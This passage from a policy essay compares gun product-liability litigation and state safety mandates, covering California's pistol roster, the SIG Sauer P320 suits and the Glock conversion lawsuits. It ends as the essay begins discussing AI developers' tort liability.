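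They also argue that the Constitution protects the banned pistols because people commonly own them in the rest of the country. The state answers that these pistols are common only because makers left the features off. At oral argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer suggested that the same rule would be constitutional if the features had come standard. On that view, the industry's design choices would determine which safety rules a state may impose. But under the state's view, a legislature could require a feature that hardly any gun has and still argue that it had not banned handguns.

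The appeal was still undecided in September 2026. CRPA says that the list would freeze again if the court lifted the order against microstamping. The state says that a 2023 law has already removed microstamping from the requirements for listing a pistol, which would make another freeze unlikely. The 2023 law applies to dealers' sales from 2028 at the earliest, and only if the state finds that microstamping works.

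The US Justice Department also sued on July 1, 2026 to stop California from enforcing the roster and its new ban on pistols that criminals can easily convert to automatic fire, according to *DOJ Challenges California's Sale Ban Glock-Style Handguns* (2026). Blocher and Buccafusco see a wider imbalance in Second Amendment law, which protects increasingly powerful modern weapons but makes new rules about them harder to pass.

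### Did the rules reduce injuries?

Researchers have studied bans on cheap handguns more than they have studied safety-feature requirements. Giffords, a gun-control group, cites a 2002 study that credited Maryland's ban with an 8.6 percent fall in gun homicides. PHLR, a public-health law research program, summarizes a 2005 review that found some evidence that banned guns had become less common among Maryland's crime guns. But a study of all 50 states from 1970 to 1997 found that, on average, such bans had no significant effect on gun homicides or suicides. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence on these bans inconclusive. The Maryland homicide finding covers one state in a decade when homicide rates were changing across the country, so it is weak evidence of what a similar ban would do elsewhere.

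No published study seems to have measured whether California's indicator and disconnect rules prevented any shootings. RAND (2026), the final report of a decade-long project, drew on 207 studies of 18 kinds of gun policy and found rigorous research lacking in many areas.

The best estimates of how many deaths these features could prevent come from reviews of individual deaths. In *Unintentional and undetermined firearm related deaths*, Vernick, O'Brien and colleagues (2003) judged that personalization, a loaded-chamber indicator or a magazine disconnect might have prevented 44 percent of the deaths they examined. They projected that about 442 people would have survived in 2000 if every gun in the country had had all three. Personalization, which California does not require, accounted for the largest share. Like the GAO's 1991 estimate, this one is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

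Any effect in California would also be hard to detect. If about 100 Americans a year die because someone thought a gun was unloaded, California's share by population would be about a dozen. Only a small fraction of the state's guns have the new features, so a successful rule might so far have prevented less than one death a year, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

### Mandates, liability and the exemption for old models

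A hypothetical example shows why exempting older models matters. A company sells 50,000 pistols a year in a state and makes $100 on each. Adding a required feature costs $4 a gun, plus $1 million in the first year for redesign and testing.

| Invented case | First-year profit if it keeps the old pistol | First-year profit if it redesigns | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0 | $3.8 million | Redesigns |
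| Old pistol exempt and still popular, with 45,000 sales | $4.5 million | $3.8 million | Keeps the old pistol |
| Old pistol exempt but outdated, with 25,000 sales | $2.5 million | $3.8 million | Redesigns |

If its old pistol were not exempt, the company would find even a feature costing far more than $4 worth adding. Because the pistol is exempt, the company waits until it loses its appeal. This fits what happened in California, where companies responded slowly before 2013 and faster after 2023. The end of the microstamping requirement also explains much of the difference, because it made redesign possible again.

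In 2020 California tried to phase out the exemption by requiring that three older pistols come off the list for each new one added, but a federal judge blocked that rule in a separate suit. A legislature could instead set an end date for the exemption. That would give makers time to redesign, but it would make the law more burdensome and therefore more open to constitutional challenge.

Liability law does not formally exempt old designs, so a person injured by a 1990 model can sue over it. In practice, the 2005 immunity law and the difficulty of proving a defect protected most makers from claims about a missing chamber load indicator or magazine disconnect. California got those features into new pistols without having to show that any maker was to blame for a death.

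A mandate works badly when legislators require something that companies cannot or will not make. California's legislature required microstamping without having to show that it was feasible, as most plaintiffs in design cases must, and no maker adopted it while the rule was in force. As a result, California buyers were left for a decade with older pistols, many of which lacked the chamber load indicator and magazine disconnect that the state also wanted. New Jersey's personalized-gun mandate had a similar weakness.

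Mandates can also make lawsuits easier to win. Fifteen companies now sell pistols in California with one or both features, so an injured person in another state can cite those pistols as a safer alternative design. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a magazine disconnect is impractical if it already fits one to the pistols it sells in California.

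## The SIG Sauer P320

California requires gun makers to add certain features. The suits over SIG Sauer's P320 pistol show what ordinary defect liability can do without such a requirement. The 2005 immunity law still allows these suits when no crime caused the shot. WBUR (2024) reported from court records that SIG Sauer, a New Hampshire company, had sold more than 2.5 million P320s. The company has faced more than a hundred suits over them.

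P320 pistols built before August 2017 could fire if dropped at certain angles, and SIG Sauer changed the design that month. In a separate complaint, owners and police officers say that the pistol goes off in a holster or pocket without anyone touching the trigger. The company denies this, and the record contains no change to the standard design since 2017.

### The safeties it has and lacks

Pulling back and releasing the P320's slide cocks the striker, a spring-driven firing pin. As in Remington's rifles, a sear holds it back, and a lock should catch it if the sear slips. A trigger pull moves both out of the way. *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (Bibas, 2025), an appeals court opinion in an immigration agent's suit, explains that these internal safeties only keep the gun from firing while the trigger stays still, so they don't help if something presses the trigger by accident.

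External safeties address that risk. A thumb safety is a switch that locks the trigger until the user flips it. A tabbed trigger, which Glock pistols have, contains a small lever in its center that must be pressed before the trigger will move. The standard P320 has neither device, though SIG Sauer sells a version with a thumb safety.

The original P320 design had both a manual thumb safety and a trigger safety. *Plaintiff's Motion for Class Certification* (Williams, Dameron and colleagues, 2024), filed for Missouri owners, cites testimony by a company representative that the marketing staff removed them as standard features and decided not to offer the trigger safety even as an option. The representative agreed that a manual safety "could augment safer handling". But an officer who forgets to switch off a thumb safety cannot fire.

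### Firing when dropped

When a pistol lands on its back end, the frame stops but the trigger tends to keep moving, as if someone had pulled it. A heavier trigger is harder to stop. The US Army, which chose the P320 as its new sidearm in 2017, found the problem in its own drop tests. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, the striker of a dropped pistol hit and set off the primer, the part of a cartridge that ignites the powder. SIG Sauer corrected the problem with lighter parts in the trigger mechanism, but the change may have contributed to two triggers splintering in later trials.

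Civilian owners learned of the problem from YouTube and a lawsuit. GUNSweek's *SIG Sauer issues voluntary upgrade of P320 pistol* (2017) noted that several YouTube channels had dropped P320s and got them to fire. The lawsuit alleged that a police officer's P320 had shot him when it fell. Chastain's *SIG SAUER to Offer "Voluntary Upgrade" of P320 Pistols* (2017) reported that both the suit and the controversy over drop tests came before the company's announcement of August 8, 2017.

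In that announcement, SIG Sauer (2017) conceded that dropping the pistol "beyond U.S. standards for safety" might make it fire, and credited its police, government and military customers with prompting the improvements. The pistol had indeed passed the industry's voluntary test, but the standards had missed a real hazard.

The upgrade reduced the weight of the trigger, sear and striker, according to Shooting Sports Retailer (2017). It also added a disconnector, a part that keeps the trigger from releasing the striker unless the slide is fully closed. GunsAmerica's *SIG Releases Details about their P320 Voluntary Upgrade Program* reported that SIG offered the upgrade to individuals, police departments and dealers, and that it covered essentially every P320 made until then.

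The company did not recall the roughly 500,000 pistols already in customers' hands. In a Q&A for owners, printed in Guns & Ammo (2017), it answered "Yes" when asked whether the unaltered pistol was safe. Ruger had taken the same position when it offered to convert its old revolvers.

SIG Sauer most likely developed the new trigger because of the Army. By the time of the announcement, the company had already fitted it to some 50 pistols delivered to the 101st Airborne Division, according to The Truth About Guns. It probably offered the trigger to everyone else that week because of the videos and the bad press. Liability may have played a part, since one suit was already pending and more were foreseeable, but no jury had yet ruled against the P320 and dozens of the suits came later.

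### Firing in the holster

Many of the later suits come from police officers. Michael Colwell, a sergeant in Troy, New York, testified that his holstered P320 fired and hit him in the leg as he reached across his body for a training taser. Neither side disputes that a P320 fires only if its trigger moves, according to the Second Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Colwell v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (2026). They disagree about what moved the trigger and whether a reasonable design would have prevented it.

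The gunsmith James Tertin and the ergonomics specialist William Vigilante have testified for many of the plaintiffs. Tertin found that the P320's trigger travels a quarter as far as a Glock's. The sear holds the striker by an overlap of 0.04 inches, less than the thickness of a dime, and less than a tenth of an inch of trigger movement releases the safety lock. The theory in the immigration agent's suit is that debris or the holster pressed the trigger slightly and released the lock, and that the jolt of drawing the gun then dislodged the sear. Both experts also made videos in which pressing the side of the trigger moved it on a P320 but not on a gun with a tabbed trigger.

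SIG Sauer's expert measured the average force of a full trigger pull at 6.4 pounds, which is a lot for a stray object to apply. The company stated in *Federal Court of Appeals Orders Dismissal of P320 Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) that nobody, including the plaintiffs' experts, had ever made a P320 fire without a trigger pull. SIG Sauer also has evidence against some of the accounts. Emergency responders recorded that Colwell's pistol fired while he was still holstering it. An officer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, withdrew his suit after his department concluded that his handling had caused the shot. SIG Sauer announced in *Georgia State Court Dismisses P320 Case* (2026) that another suit had ended after a police officer admitted the trigger was pulled.

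This evidence is strong against the idea that the pistol goes off by itself, but weaker against the claim that something other than a finger can move the trigger too easily. Plaintiffs have supported that claim with bench tests showing a difference between triggers, but in the cases that reached the appeals courts, their experts had not tried to recreate the accidents with the actual holsters and movements.

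The number of complaints gives some reason to suspect the design. Williams and colleagues cite testimony that SIG Sauer had received more than 200 reports of unintended P320 shots, far more than for any of its other pistols. That is at least 80 per million sold, compared with about 127 per million for Ruger's old revolver by 1981. The comparison is rough because publicity encourages people to report, and some of the P320 reports may involve pistols that fired when dropped, a problem the company had already fixed.

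### Verdicts and rulings

| Case | Plaintiff's account | Outcome | Later rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang, federal court in Georgia, June 2024 | Fired as he took the holstered pistol off his belt | $2.35 million for Lang | Trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2025; appeal argued in February 2026 |
| Abrahams, state court in Philadelphia, November 2024 | Fired in his pocket as he went downstairs | $1 million, plus $10 million in punitive damages | Judge struck the punitive damages in June 2025 and left the defect finding in place |
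| Glasscock, federal class action in Missouri | Had no accident, but said he overpaid for a defective gun | Trial judge certified a class of owners | Appeals court ordered dismissal in July 2026 |
| Cole, federal court in Maine, August 2026 | Fired in its holster while he was on duty | Unanimous jury for SIG Sauer | |

Robert Lang won the first verdict against SIG Sauer over a P320 firing unintentionally, according to Connecticut Public (2025). The jury's objections to the design included its lack of a trigger safety. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit To Vacate Product Liability Verdict* (2025) argues that the verdict rested on speculative expert testimony. Riggall's *11th Circ. Notes Lack Of Info On Why Gun Fired* (2026) reports that the judges at the appeal hearing also seemed troubled that Lang could not explain how the gun went off.

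George Abrahams won a larger award, $11 million, in Philadelphia. His lawyers argued that SIG Sauer had predicted the design would injure customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Gunmaker Sig Sauer Must Pay $11 Million Over Pistol That Fired Accidentally* (2024). The company said jurors also found Abrahams negligent. He did not deny that the trigger had moved, and SIG Sauer (2025) said he agreed it was pulled all the way back with at least seven pounds of force. The judge later struck the $10 million in punitive damages and, Abrahams's lawyer told Security Management, gave no reason (*Pennsylvania Judge Vacates $10 Million Penalty Against SIG SAUER*). Both sides said they would appeal.

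Most of the appeals have been about what experts may tell the jury. Three federal appeals courts have let Tertin and Vigilante explain why they think the design is defective, but allowed judges to bar them from testifying that the defect caused a particular shot. Those courts still sent the cases to trial, reasoning that jurors can handle the pistol and holster and decide for themselves. A fourth court ended a similar suit in 2025 because the plaintiff had no clear evidence of what did or did not touch the trigger. Verdicts may therefore depend heavily on whether jurors believe the injured person.

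The court in Colwell's appeal also treated the two external safeties differently. It let him go to trial over the missing tab, which works without the user doing anything, but not over the thumb safety, because he had no evidence that he would have had it switched on.

The class action was potentially the most expensive suit for the company, because a class action of this kind would make the maker pay for every gun it sold, while an injury suit makes it pay only for an accident that someone can prove. Joshua Glasscock sued on behalf of Missouri buyers of P320s without a thumb safety. SIG Sauer had shipped more than 19,000 of these pistols to the state's dealers by April 2022. *Glasscock v. Sig Sauer, Inc* (Shepherd, 2026) held that he had no right to sue in federal court because his own pistol had never misfired, and that a risk of misfiring was not an injury.

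New Jersey may get around that obstacle. The state has sued SIG Sauer for consumer fraud and wants to force a recall (Simpson, 2026, *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer*).

Simpson also reported the verdict in a Maine lawsuit by David Cole, a sheriff's detective who said his hands were not on the pistol when it shot him in 2022. Andrews (2026), in *Jury sides with Sig Sauer in lawsuit by Maine detective*, wrote that Cole was walking to his pickup truck at the time. The jury found no defect in the pistol's design or manufacture and no negligence.

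### Police and military buyers

Large buyers can demand a different pistol without proving anything in court. The military requires a thumb safety on every M17 and M18, its versions of the P320, and SIG Sauer supplies it. Police departments could have ordered one too, but Troy's department chose the pistol without it, and its sergeant was hurt.

Some police forces have dropped the P320. Williams and colleagues name eleven agencies that they say lost confidence in it, including Philadelphia's transit police in 2019 and Milwaukee's police, who had switched to Glocks by late 2022. Washington State's police training commission stopped allowing the pistol in its facilities in October 2024, after a recruit's P320 went off. Security Management reported that the commission made the ban permanent in March 2025, after a four-month investigation.

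Most buyers seem to have stayed. SIG Sauer said in 2025 that more than 5,000 American law enforcement agencies used the pistol, and its list of military customers includes Canada, Switzerland and Australia. Eleven departures are few by comparison, although the list of departures was never meant to be complete. An agency that leaves also stops pressing its complaint, whereas the Army kept buying and could insist on changes.

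### New Hampshire's law

In May 2025 New Hampshire, where SIG Sauer employs about 2,000 people, enacted HB 551, which shields gunmakers from product-liability suits over the presence or absence of a magazine disconnect, a loaded-chamber indicator, technology that recognizes the user, or an external safety such as a tabbed trigger. Tabbed triggers are the main alternative that P320 plaintiffs propose. Companies remain liable for manufacturing defects, meaning mistakes in making a particular gun.

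State representative Terry Roy, who backed the bill, wrote in a post tagging SIG Sauer that companies should not be sued because they "dare manufacture products that their customers want". Robert Zimmerman, the lawyer for Lang and Abrahams, said the company was more intent on changing the law than on changing the pistol and had found allies to help. The two statements suggest that the bill was meant for SIG Sauer, but they do not show that the company asked for it.

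The law does not affect suits in other states. It matters because people from anywhere can generally sue a company in its home state, and 64 plaintiffs had filed consolidated complaints in New Hampshire's federal court in June 2024. The New Hampshire law also bars some design claims that the 2005 immunity law left open.

### Pressure without a redesign

The lawsuits have not yet led to a redesign. In a deposition that Williams and colleagues cite, a company representative testified that everything determining whether a P320 fires had stayed the same since August 2017. Zimmerman said in 2025 that he was still asking for a change, and a year later SIG Sauer was still defending the pistol as it was.

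The sums help explain this. Lang and Abrahams were awarded $3.35 million in compensation, or about $1.34 for each P320 sold. Settlements and legal fees would raise the figure, and more verdicts like these could raise it a great deal. But the company counts about 20 dismissals and won in Maine. Tertin thinks a tab would add little to the cost of a pistol. The guns already sold would be the larger problem, as they were at Ruger and Remington.

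Bad publicity worked in 2017, when anyone with a camera could drop a pistol and show it firing. Nobody has produced an equally simple test of the holster complaint, and the company has mostly disputed the later reports. One of its witnesses compared videos of P320s going off to sightings of Bigfoot. The NRA distrusts these lawsuits, as it does other product-liability suits. NRA-ILA's *Gun owners should approach firearm product liability suits with discernment* (2025) acknowledged that some guns may have defects, but linked the lawyers suing SIG Sauer to the gun-control movement.

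## Glock pistols and machine-gun conversion

In the P320 suits, an unaltered pistol injured the person carrying it. The suits against Glock, an Austrian company with an American subsidiary, concern pistols that people have altered. Glock designed them to fire one shot per trigger pull, but adding an illegal part makes them fire continuously. This is the closest match in the gun record to AI misuse, because third parties alter a lawful product to do greater harm.

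Chicago sued Glock in 2024, and other cities and states followed. In late 2025 Glock withdrew most of its models and introduced a new line. Many people in the gun trade saw this as an attempt to block the illegal conversion part. No court had ordered the change, and no jury had made Glock pay anything.

### How common conversion has become

People usually call the conversion part a "Glock switch", although Glock does not make it. The ATF told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that federal law treats the device itself as a machine gun, so having one is generally a crime even if it is not fitted to a pistol. A converted pistol can empty a 30-round magazine in two seconds, according to the *Ruger RXM Letter* (2025), which the gun-control group Everytown sent to another gunmaker. In May 2021, a shoot-out involving a converted Glock at a Minneapolis nightclub killed two people, including Charlie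 Johnson, a 21-year-old bystander who was due to graduate from college that day.

The Justice Department reported that police recoveries of conversion devices rose 784 percent between 2019 and 2023. CBS News' *ATF targets rise of "swift links"* puts the 2023 total at more than 5,800, which implies about 660 in 2019. These figures include devices made for rifles, so they are not a count of converted Glocks. Recoveries also rise as officers learn to recognize the devices.

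Minneapolis has a more direct measure, because microphones around the city record gunfire and can pick out automatic fire. The counts in the table come from *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against Glock* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025).

| Year | Incidents of automatic gunfire | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16 | 154 |
| 2021 | 194 | 2,033 |
| 2022 | 283 | 3,024 |
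| 2023 | 257 | 2,595 |

Incidents involved about ten rounds each in all of these years, so the increase came from more shootings, not longer bursts. The microphones cannot identify the make of gun fired. Automatic weapons were still a small part of the state's gun crime. According to CBS News' *ATF now tracking machine gun conversion devices recovered at crime scenes*, ATF traced 5,206 guns from Minnesota crime scenes in 2023, and 88 (1.7 percent) were machine guns or had been converted to fire like one.

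### The case against Glock

Chicago sued Glock, its Austrian parent and two gun stores near the city in July 2024. Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2025), a statement by the city's lawyers, alleges that Glock's design makes its pistols much easier to convert than other popular handguns. According to the statement, Glock has known this for decades and could have fixed the problem at reasonable cost, but kept the design because changing it would have hurt profits. Chicago police recovered more than 1,300 converted Glocks between the start of 2021 and May 2024, slightly more than one a day.

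Minnesota and New Jersey sued Glock in December 2024. JURIST's *Minnesota and New Jersey sue Glock* (2024) reports that the two states say Glock has known about the problem for about 40 years, since its founder demonstrated an early model fitted with a component similar to today's conversion devices. Seattle and Baltimore had also sued by October 2025, and Maryland joined Baltimore's case. Another gunmaker, Smith & Wesson, had promised in 2000 not to sell guns that owners could easily convert.

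These complaints, unlike Chicago's 1998 suit, are about one feature of one company's pistols. Minnesota has asked the court to make Glock change its design, pay civil penalties and give up the profits from sales the state considers illegal.

A plaintiff with such a complaint would normally bring a defect claim. The sole-cause rule in the 2005 immunity law makes that nearly impossible, because someone who shoots a person with a converted pistol has almost always committed a crime.

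The predicate exception has no such rule, so plaintiffs have tied the design to Glock's sales and advertising. Minnesota accuses the company of consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices, false advertising, negligence and nuisance, and says that Glock promotes the "fun" of firing an automatic pistol. Chicago says one of the two stores posted videos of a Glock clearly fitted with a conversion device and let customers try the gun at its range.

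Delaware sued Glock under a statute written for this kind of suit, the Keshall "KeKe" Anderson Safe Firearm Sales Act. Attorney General Kathleen Jennings filed the case on October 22, 2026, according to State of Delaware News' *Delaware files landmark lawsuit against Glock* (2026). The legislature passed the act in 2022 and named it after a bystander killed in a 2016 shooting with a straw-purchased gun. A federal judge dismissed the gun industry's challenge to the act, WBOC reports. Delaware alleges that Glock ignored warnings about conversion and failed to adopt measures to prevent it, according to WGMD's *Delaware Sues Glock Over Firearm Conversions* (2026).

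### Why judges let the suits continue

Glock asked judges to dismiss the suits before any evidence came out, and at least three refused. In August 2025 Judge Christian Sande ruled that neither the immunity law nor the Second Amendment barred Minnesota's claims, and that the state had adequately alleged that illegal conversion was "foreseeable and known" to Glock. In September an Illinois judge let all of Chicago's claims proceed, including those against the stores. On March 23, 2026, a Baltimore judge allowed the city's and Maryland's suit to proceed, according to Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2026).

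The trial judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so these rulings do not establish that Glock's pistols are unusually easy to convert or that Glock broke any law. They matter because they allow discovery, in which Glock has to hand over internal documents and its employees have to testify.

The plaintiffs can answer the objection that the maker is too remote from the crime better than the cities of the 1990s could, because the maker is known, unlike in most of the *Hamilton* shootings, and the feature they object to is the same in every pistol.

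The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling against Mexico is a limited obstacle to the states suing Glock. Mexico accused gunmakers of helping dealers commit crimes, whereas the states say that Glock itself broke state laws, which does not require proof that the company wanted anyone to convert a pistol.

Minnesota's suit is probably easier to attack on appeal than Delaware's because it relies on general consumer-protection laws, and courts have disagreed about whether such laws fit the predicate exception. Delaware's act avoids this problem because it regulates the gun industry by name.

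### Glock's defence

Glock argues that other people make and install the devices. *The Glock Transition*, by the gun dealer Dirty Bird USA, summarizes the company's position that illegal modification is to blame rather than the factory design, and that its pistols comply with all US requirements. The states accept that Glock does not make or sell the devices in the United States and that other companies put its logo on them. Knighton (2026) makes Glock's argument in its title, *Delaware Sues Glock Over What Third Parties Do With Third-Party Designed Switches*.

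This defence is serious because someone has to commit a federal crime to obtain the device, and usually a second crime to hurt anybody with it. Glock does not control the people who commit these crimes, and it cannot stop the supply of devices. According to the ATF letter to Grassley, China plays a key role in their availability. GUNSweek's *Glock V pistols, coming November 2025 (in the US)* reports that homemade versions became more common after a crackdown on websites that sold metal ones.

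Glock's popularity also weakens some of the evidence against the company. Gun-rights groups say in court papers that analysts put its share of the American handgun market at around 65 percent. If that is right, most converted pistols would be Glocks even if every make were equally easy to convert. Chicago's count of 1,300 converted pistols covers only Glocks, so it cannot show that the design made a difference. A better test would compare, for each make, the number of pistols converted with the number sold.

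Plaintiffs reply that the devices are made for this kind of pistol. *Gun groups sue over NY law* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that Sam Levy, Everytown's director of policy, told Gothamist that the devices work only on a type of pistol that is "uniquely vulnerable". If discovery supports Levy, Glock's market share would no longer explain the pattern.

Any product can be altered, so holding makers liable for every alteration would put no limit on their liability. Minnesota's attorney general is also investigating Hyundai and Kia for selling cars without standard anti-theft technology. Thieves stole the cars and used them in violent crimes. The Glock and car cases suggest a narrower rule. A maker would be liable if it knew that people commonly altered or stole its product to do harm, if competing products were much harder to misuse in that way, and if a cheap change would have made its product similarly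 hard to misuse. Under this rule, Glock's case would depend heavily on facts about the fix, including how much it costs and how long it keeps working.

### The withdrawal and the V series

The main events took place over a little more than two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Chicago sues Glock |
| December 2024 | Minnesota and New Jersey sue |
| July 2025 | A California Senate committee considers a ban on the sale of convertible pistols |
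| August and September 2025 | Judges let the Minnesota and Chicago suits proceed |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs the ban; later that month Glock announces that it will drop most of its models |
| November 30, 2025 | Glock's last shipments of those models |
| December 2025 | The V series goes on sale, and within weeks there are reports of devices that work on it |
| March 2026 | A judge lets the suit by Baltimore and Maryland proceed |
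| May 2026 | New York bans the sale of convertible pistols |
| July 2026 | California's ban takes effect |
| October 2026 | Maryland's ban becomes law; Delaware sues Glock |
| November 2026 | Glock sues Maryland |

The first news of the V series came from Lenny Magill, who runs a large Glock store. In a video on October 20, 2025, he said Glock would discontinue nearly all of its older pistols and speculated that the replacements would not accept a conversion device, according to Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols*. Glock confirmed the withdrawal the next day. It stopped shipping more than 30 models, including the Glock 17 and Glock 19, and kept five slim ones. Shooting Illustrated's *Glock Models Retired for a New “V” Line* lists ten V-series pistols for general sale and four for particular distributors.

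Glock did not mention conversion. It said the V series would "establish a baseline of products while simplifying our processes". In another statement, quoted in Gun Talk's *Why GLOCK Is Phasing Out Legacy Models and Launching the "V" Series*, the company described "a strategic decision to reduce our current commercial portfolio" to focus on innovation and growth.

Campaigners claimed the change as a victory. Everytown cited its "years of pressure" on Glock in the heading of its statement, and said the redesign would be an important milestone if testing showed that it prevented easy conversion.

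The condition was sensible. *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, an article on a concealed-carry website, described online pictures and videos of a device that worked on the new pistols, but acknowledged that nobody had officially confirmed the reports. The same site had already explained why some gun owners were angry about the V series. Many of them suspected that Glock had quietly changed the pistol to satisfy its opponents.

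### What caused the redesign

Glock had not paid any damages, and no judge had ordered a new design, so neither can have been the direct cause of the change. Both had become more serious threats in the two months before the announcement, after judges in Minnesota and Chicago allowed discovery. Every unchanged pistol Glock sold after that would also have added to the profits Minnesota wants it to give up.

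Gun writers mostly attributed the withdrawal to California. The Shooting Wire thought that Glock had long wanted to shorten its product list but that the California ban "doubtlessly" sped up the change. Bearing Arms' *Gun World Buzzing Over Glock's Decision to Discontinue Dozens of Models* (2025) attributed the withdrawal to both the laws and the suits.

Glock's engineers must have begun work on its 14 new models before California's law was signed, because the pistols were ready to ship within about six weeks of being announced. The engineers could still have been preparing for the law, since the bill was already before a Senate committee on July 1, 2025, with Everytown among its sponsors, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2025).

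California's law alone does not explain well why Glock changed its whole product line. The only Glocks on the state's approved list were third-generation models, as Bearing Arms notes, yet Glock also withdrew fourth- and fifth-generation pistols that California dealers could not sell to ordinary customers. A pistol with new internal parts would probably have needed a loaded-chamber indicator and a magazine disconnect to get back onto the list. GUNSweek doubted that the California law was Glock's main worry, partly because it expected the Supreme Court to strike the law down.

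The ban is a more plausible cause if Glock expected other states to copy it, as New York, Connecticut and Maryland did within a year. The lawsuits are plausible for a similar reason, because they concerned pistols that Glock was selling across the country and could have led to orders in several states at once.

Ordinary product renewal probably explains part of Glock's decision to replace its older pistols with the V series. *Glock Phases Out Legacy Pistol Lineup in Bold Strategic Overhaul*, from a gun-rights group, mentions low-selling variants and dated designs alongside the lawsuits. The V series also has far fewer versions than the old line, which makes it cheaper to sell. But Glock could have shortened its catalogue by dropping only the slow sellers, and it also replaced the Glock 17 and Glock 19, its best-known pistols, with new ones that had nearly the same names.

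Glock's silence about conversion is weak evidence either way, since it had good reasons not to explain itself. If it had announced that the V series blocked the devices, the cities could have argued that the new pistol was a safer alternative design that Glock might have sold years earlier. The announcement would also have angered customers who saw any concession as a betrayal. Ruger and Remington were similarly careful about what they said when they improved their guns.

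The prospect of losing several state markets, together with the pending suits, seems the most likely reason for the new design. The wish for a simpler product line helps explain why Glock dropped so many models at once. The evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the bans from that of the suits, because Glock faced both at the same time. Everytown was also behind both, sponsoring the California bill while its lawyers represented Chicago. Internal documents from discovery might eventually settle the question.

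### The bans and Glock's response

The four state bans differ in how they decide which pistols are illegal to sell. New York's covers any semiautomatic pistol that a person can readily convert by hand or with household tools, and the State Police must decide which models qualify. Existing owners can keep their guns and sell them privately, and police can still buy the banned models. Connecticut bans importing, advertising and selling newly made handguns that people can "readily" convert. Maryland's law instead identifies the banned pistols by a trigger component that Glock pioneered more than 40 years ago and that other makers also use. It became law on October 1, 2026, but the ban on making and selling these pistols starts on January 1, 2027.

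Glock has challenged two of these laws with different arguments. In Connecticut, it says that the ban should not apply to its pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*). It later complained that officials gave no clear answer when it asked which pistols were illegal (Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban*). The industry's trade association, another gunmaker and a retailer filed a similar suit on the same day as Glock (Law360's *Gun Industry Says Conn. Pistol Ban Violates 2nd Amendment*).

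Glock could not easily argue in Maryland that the ban does not cover its pistols, because the law names the part. Glock sued on November 20, 2026, with the trade association, other makers and a local gun shop. They argue that the Second Amendment protects handguns that Americans commonly own, whatever a criminal might do to them. NSSF (2026), which calls the banned pistols popular, and Knighton's *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban* (2026) both reported the suit. According to Bloomberg Tax's *NRA, Firearms Advocates Sue Maryland Over State’s Glock Ban*, gun-rights groups had already sued Maryland in October, relying on the 2008 Supreme Court decision that struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban.

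Federal judge Richard Bennett declined to block the Maryland law while that earlier case continues, a ruling the state's attorney general welcomed (CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*). The gun groups dropped their challenge to California's ban in April 2026, but the federal government sued over it in July. The bans remain in place for now, but their survival depends on whether a pistol's popularity protects it, which the courts have not decided. If it does, a maker with most of the market has strong protection against being forced to change its design.

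Glock's new suit shows how much a closed market can cost. The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026) reports that Shadow Systems, a smaller gun maker suing alongside Glock, claims California's ban cost it 11 percent of its business, or nearly $3.8 million a year. That implies annual revenue of about $35 million. The ban had been in force for less than five months, so the yearly figure is probably a projection, and the company has reason to stress its losses. Even so, the claimed loss is more than the $3.35 million in compensation that two juries awarded against SIG Sauer, a much larger company, over the P320.

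A ban also covers every pistol that meets its terms, whereas a suit against Glock cannot stop other companies from selling the design that Glock gave up. In November 2025 Everytown wrote to Ruger about the RXM, a pistol similar to Glock's. An Associated Press story in the Alaska Legislature's files quotes Everytown's Nick Suplina as saying that targeting manufacturers "really puts the pressure where it belongs". In August 2026, ten months after Everytown had claimed some credit for Glock's redesign, Levy was still saying that the industry refused to update its designs.

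### Have conversions fallen?

Nobody seems to have published evidence that the V series reduced conversions. The available counts either stop before it went on sale or do not record which model a device was fitted to. *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co* (O'Neal, 2026) reports that the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, announced in November 2026 that its detectives had seized nearly 1,000 devices. That is about a sixth of the number police recovered nationwide in 2023. The seizure suggests that the devices were still plentiful a year after the redesign, but it does not show whether they worked on the new pistols.

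A large effect was unlikely so soon. Glock has sold pistols in the United States for about 40 years, and the older ones are still as easy to convert. New guns also take time to reach criminals. In the data behind Chicago's 1998 suit, the median time between sale and crime was 834 days for guns from the distributors the city sued. If that still holds, half of the first V-series pistols that police eventually recover from crimes will turn up in the spring of 2028 or later.

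A fall in automatic gunfire before then would need another explanation. Minneapolis recorded 9 percent fewer such incidents in 2023 than in 2022, a year before Minnesota sued and two years before Glock changed its pistols. More prosecutions, more seizures of conversion devices and a general fall in shootings could all lower the count. A useful test would compare the share of V-series pistols that police find converted with the share for earlier Glock models at the same age.

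If the reports of conversion devices for the V series are accurate, Glock's redesign made existing devices useless on new pistols but did not stop people from making new ones. The redesign could still prevent some shootings, because a person with an old device and a new pistol would have to find a newer one. The number prevented depends on how quickly the new devices spread and whether Glock changes the pistol again.

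## What AI developers can be sued for

No federal law gives AI developers the protection that gunmakers have had since 2005. Someone hurt by a crime committed with the help of a model can sue its developer under ordinary tort law, as crime victims sued gunmakers in the 1990s. Judges have decided few such cases. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that existing law already exposes developers to large claims, especially those that lag behind the industry's best safety practices. The three also expected courts in different states to disagree.

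### Users, criminals and agents

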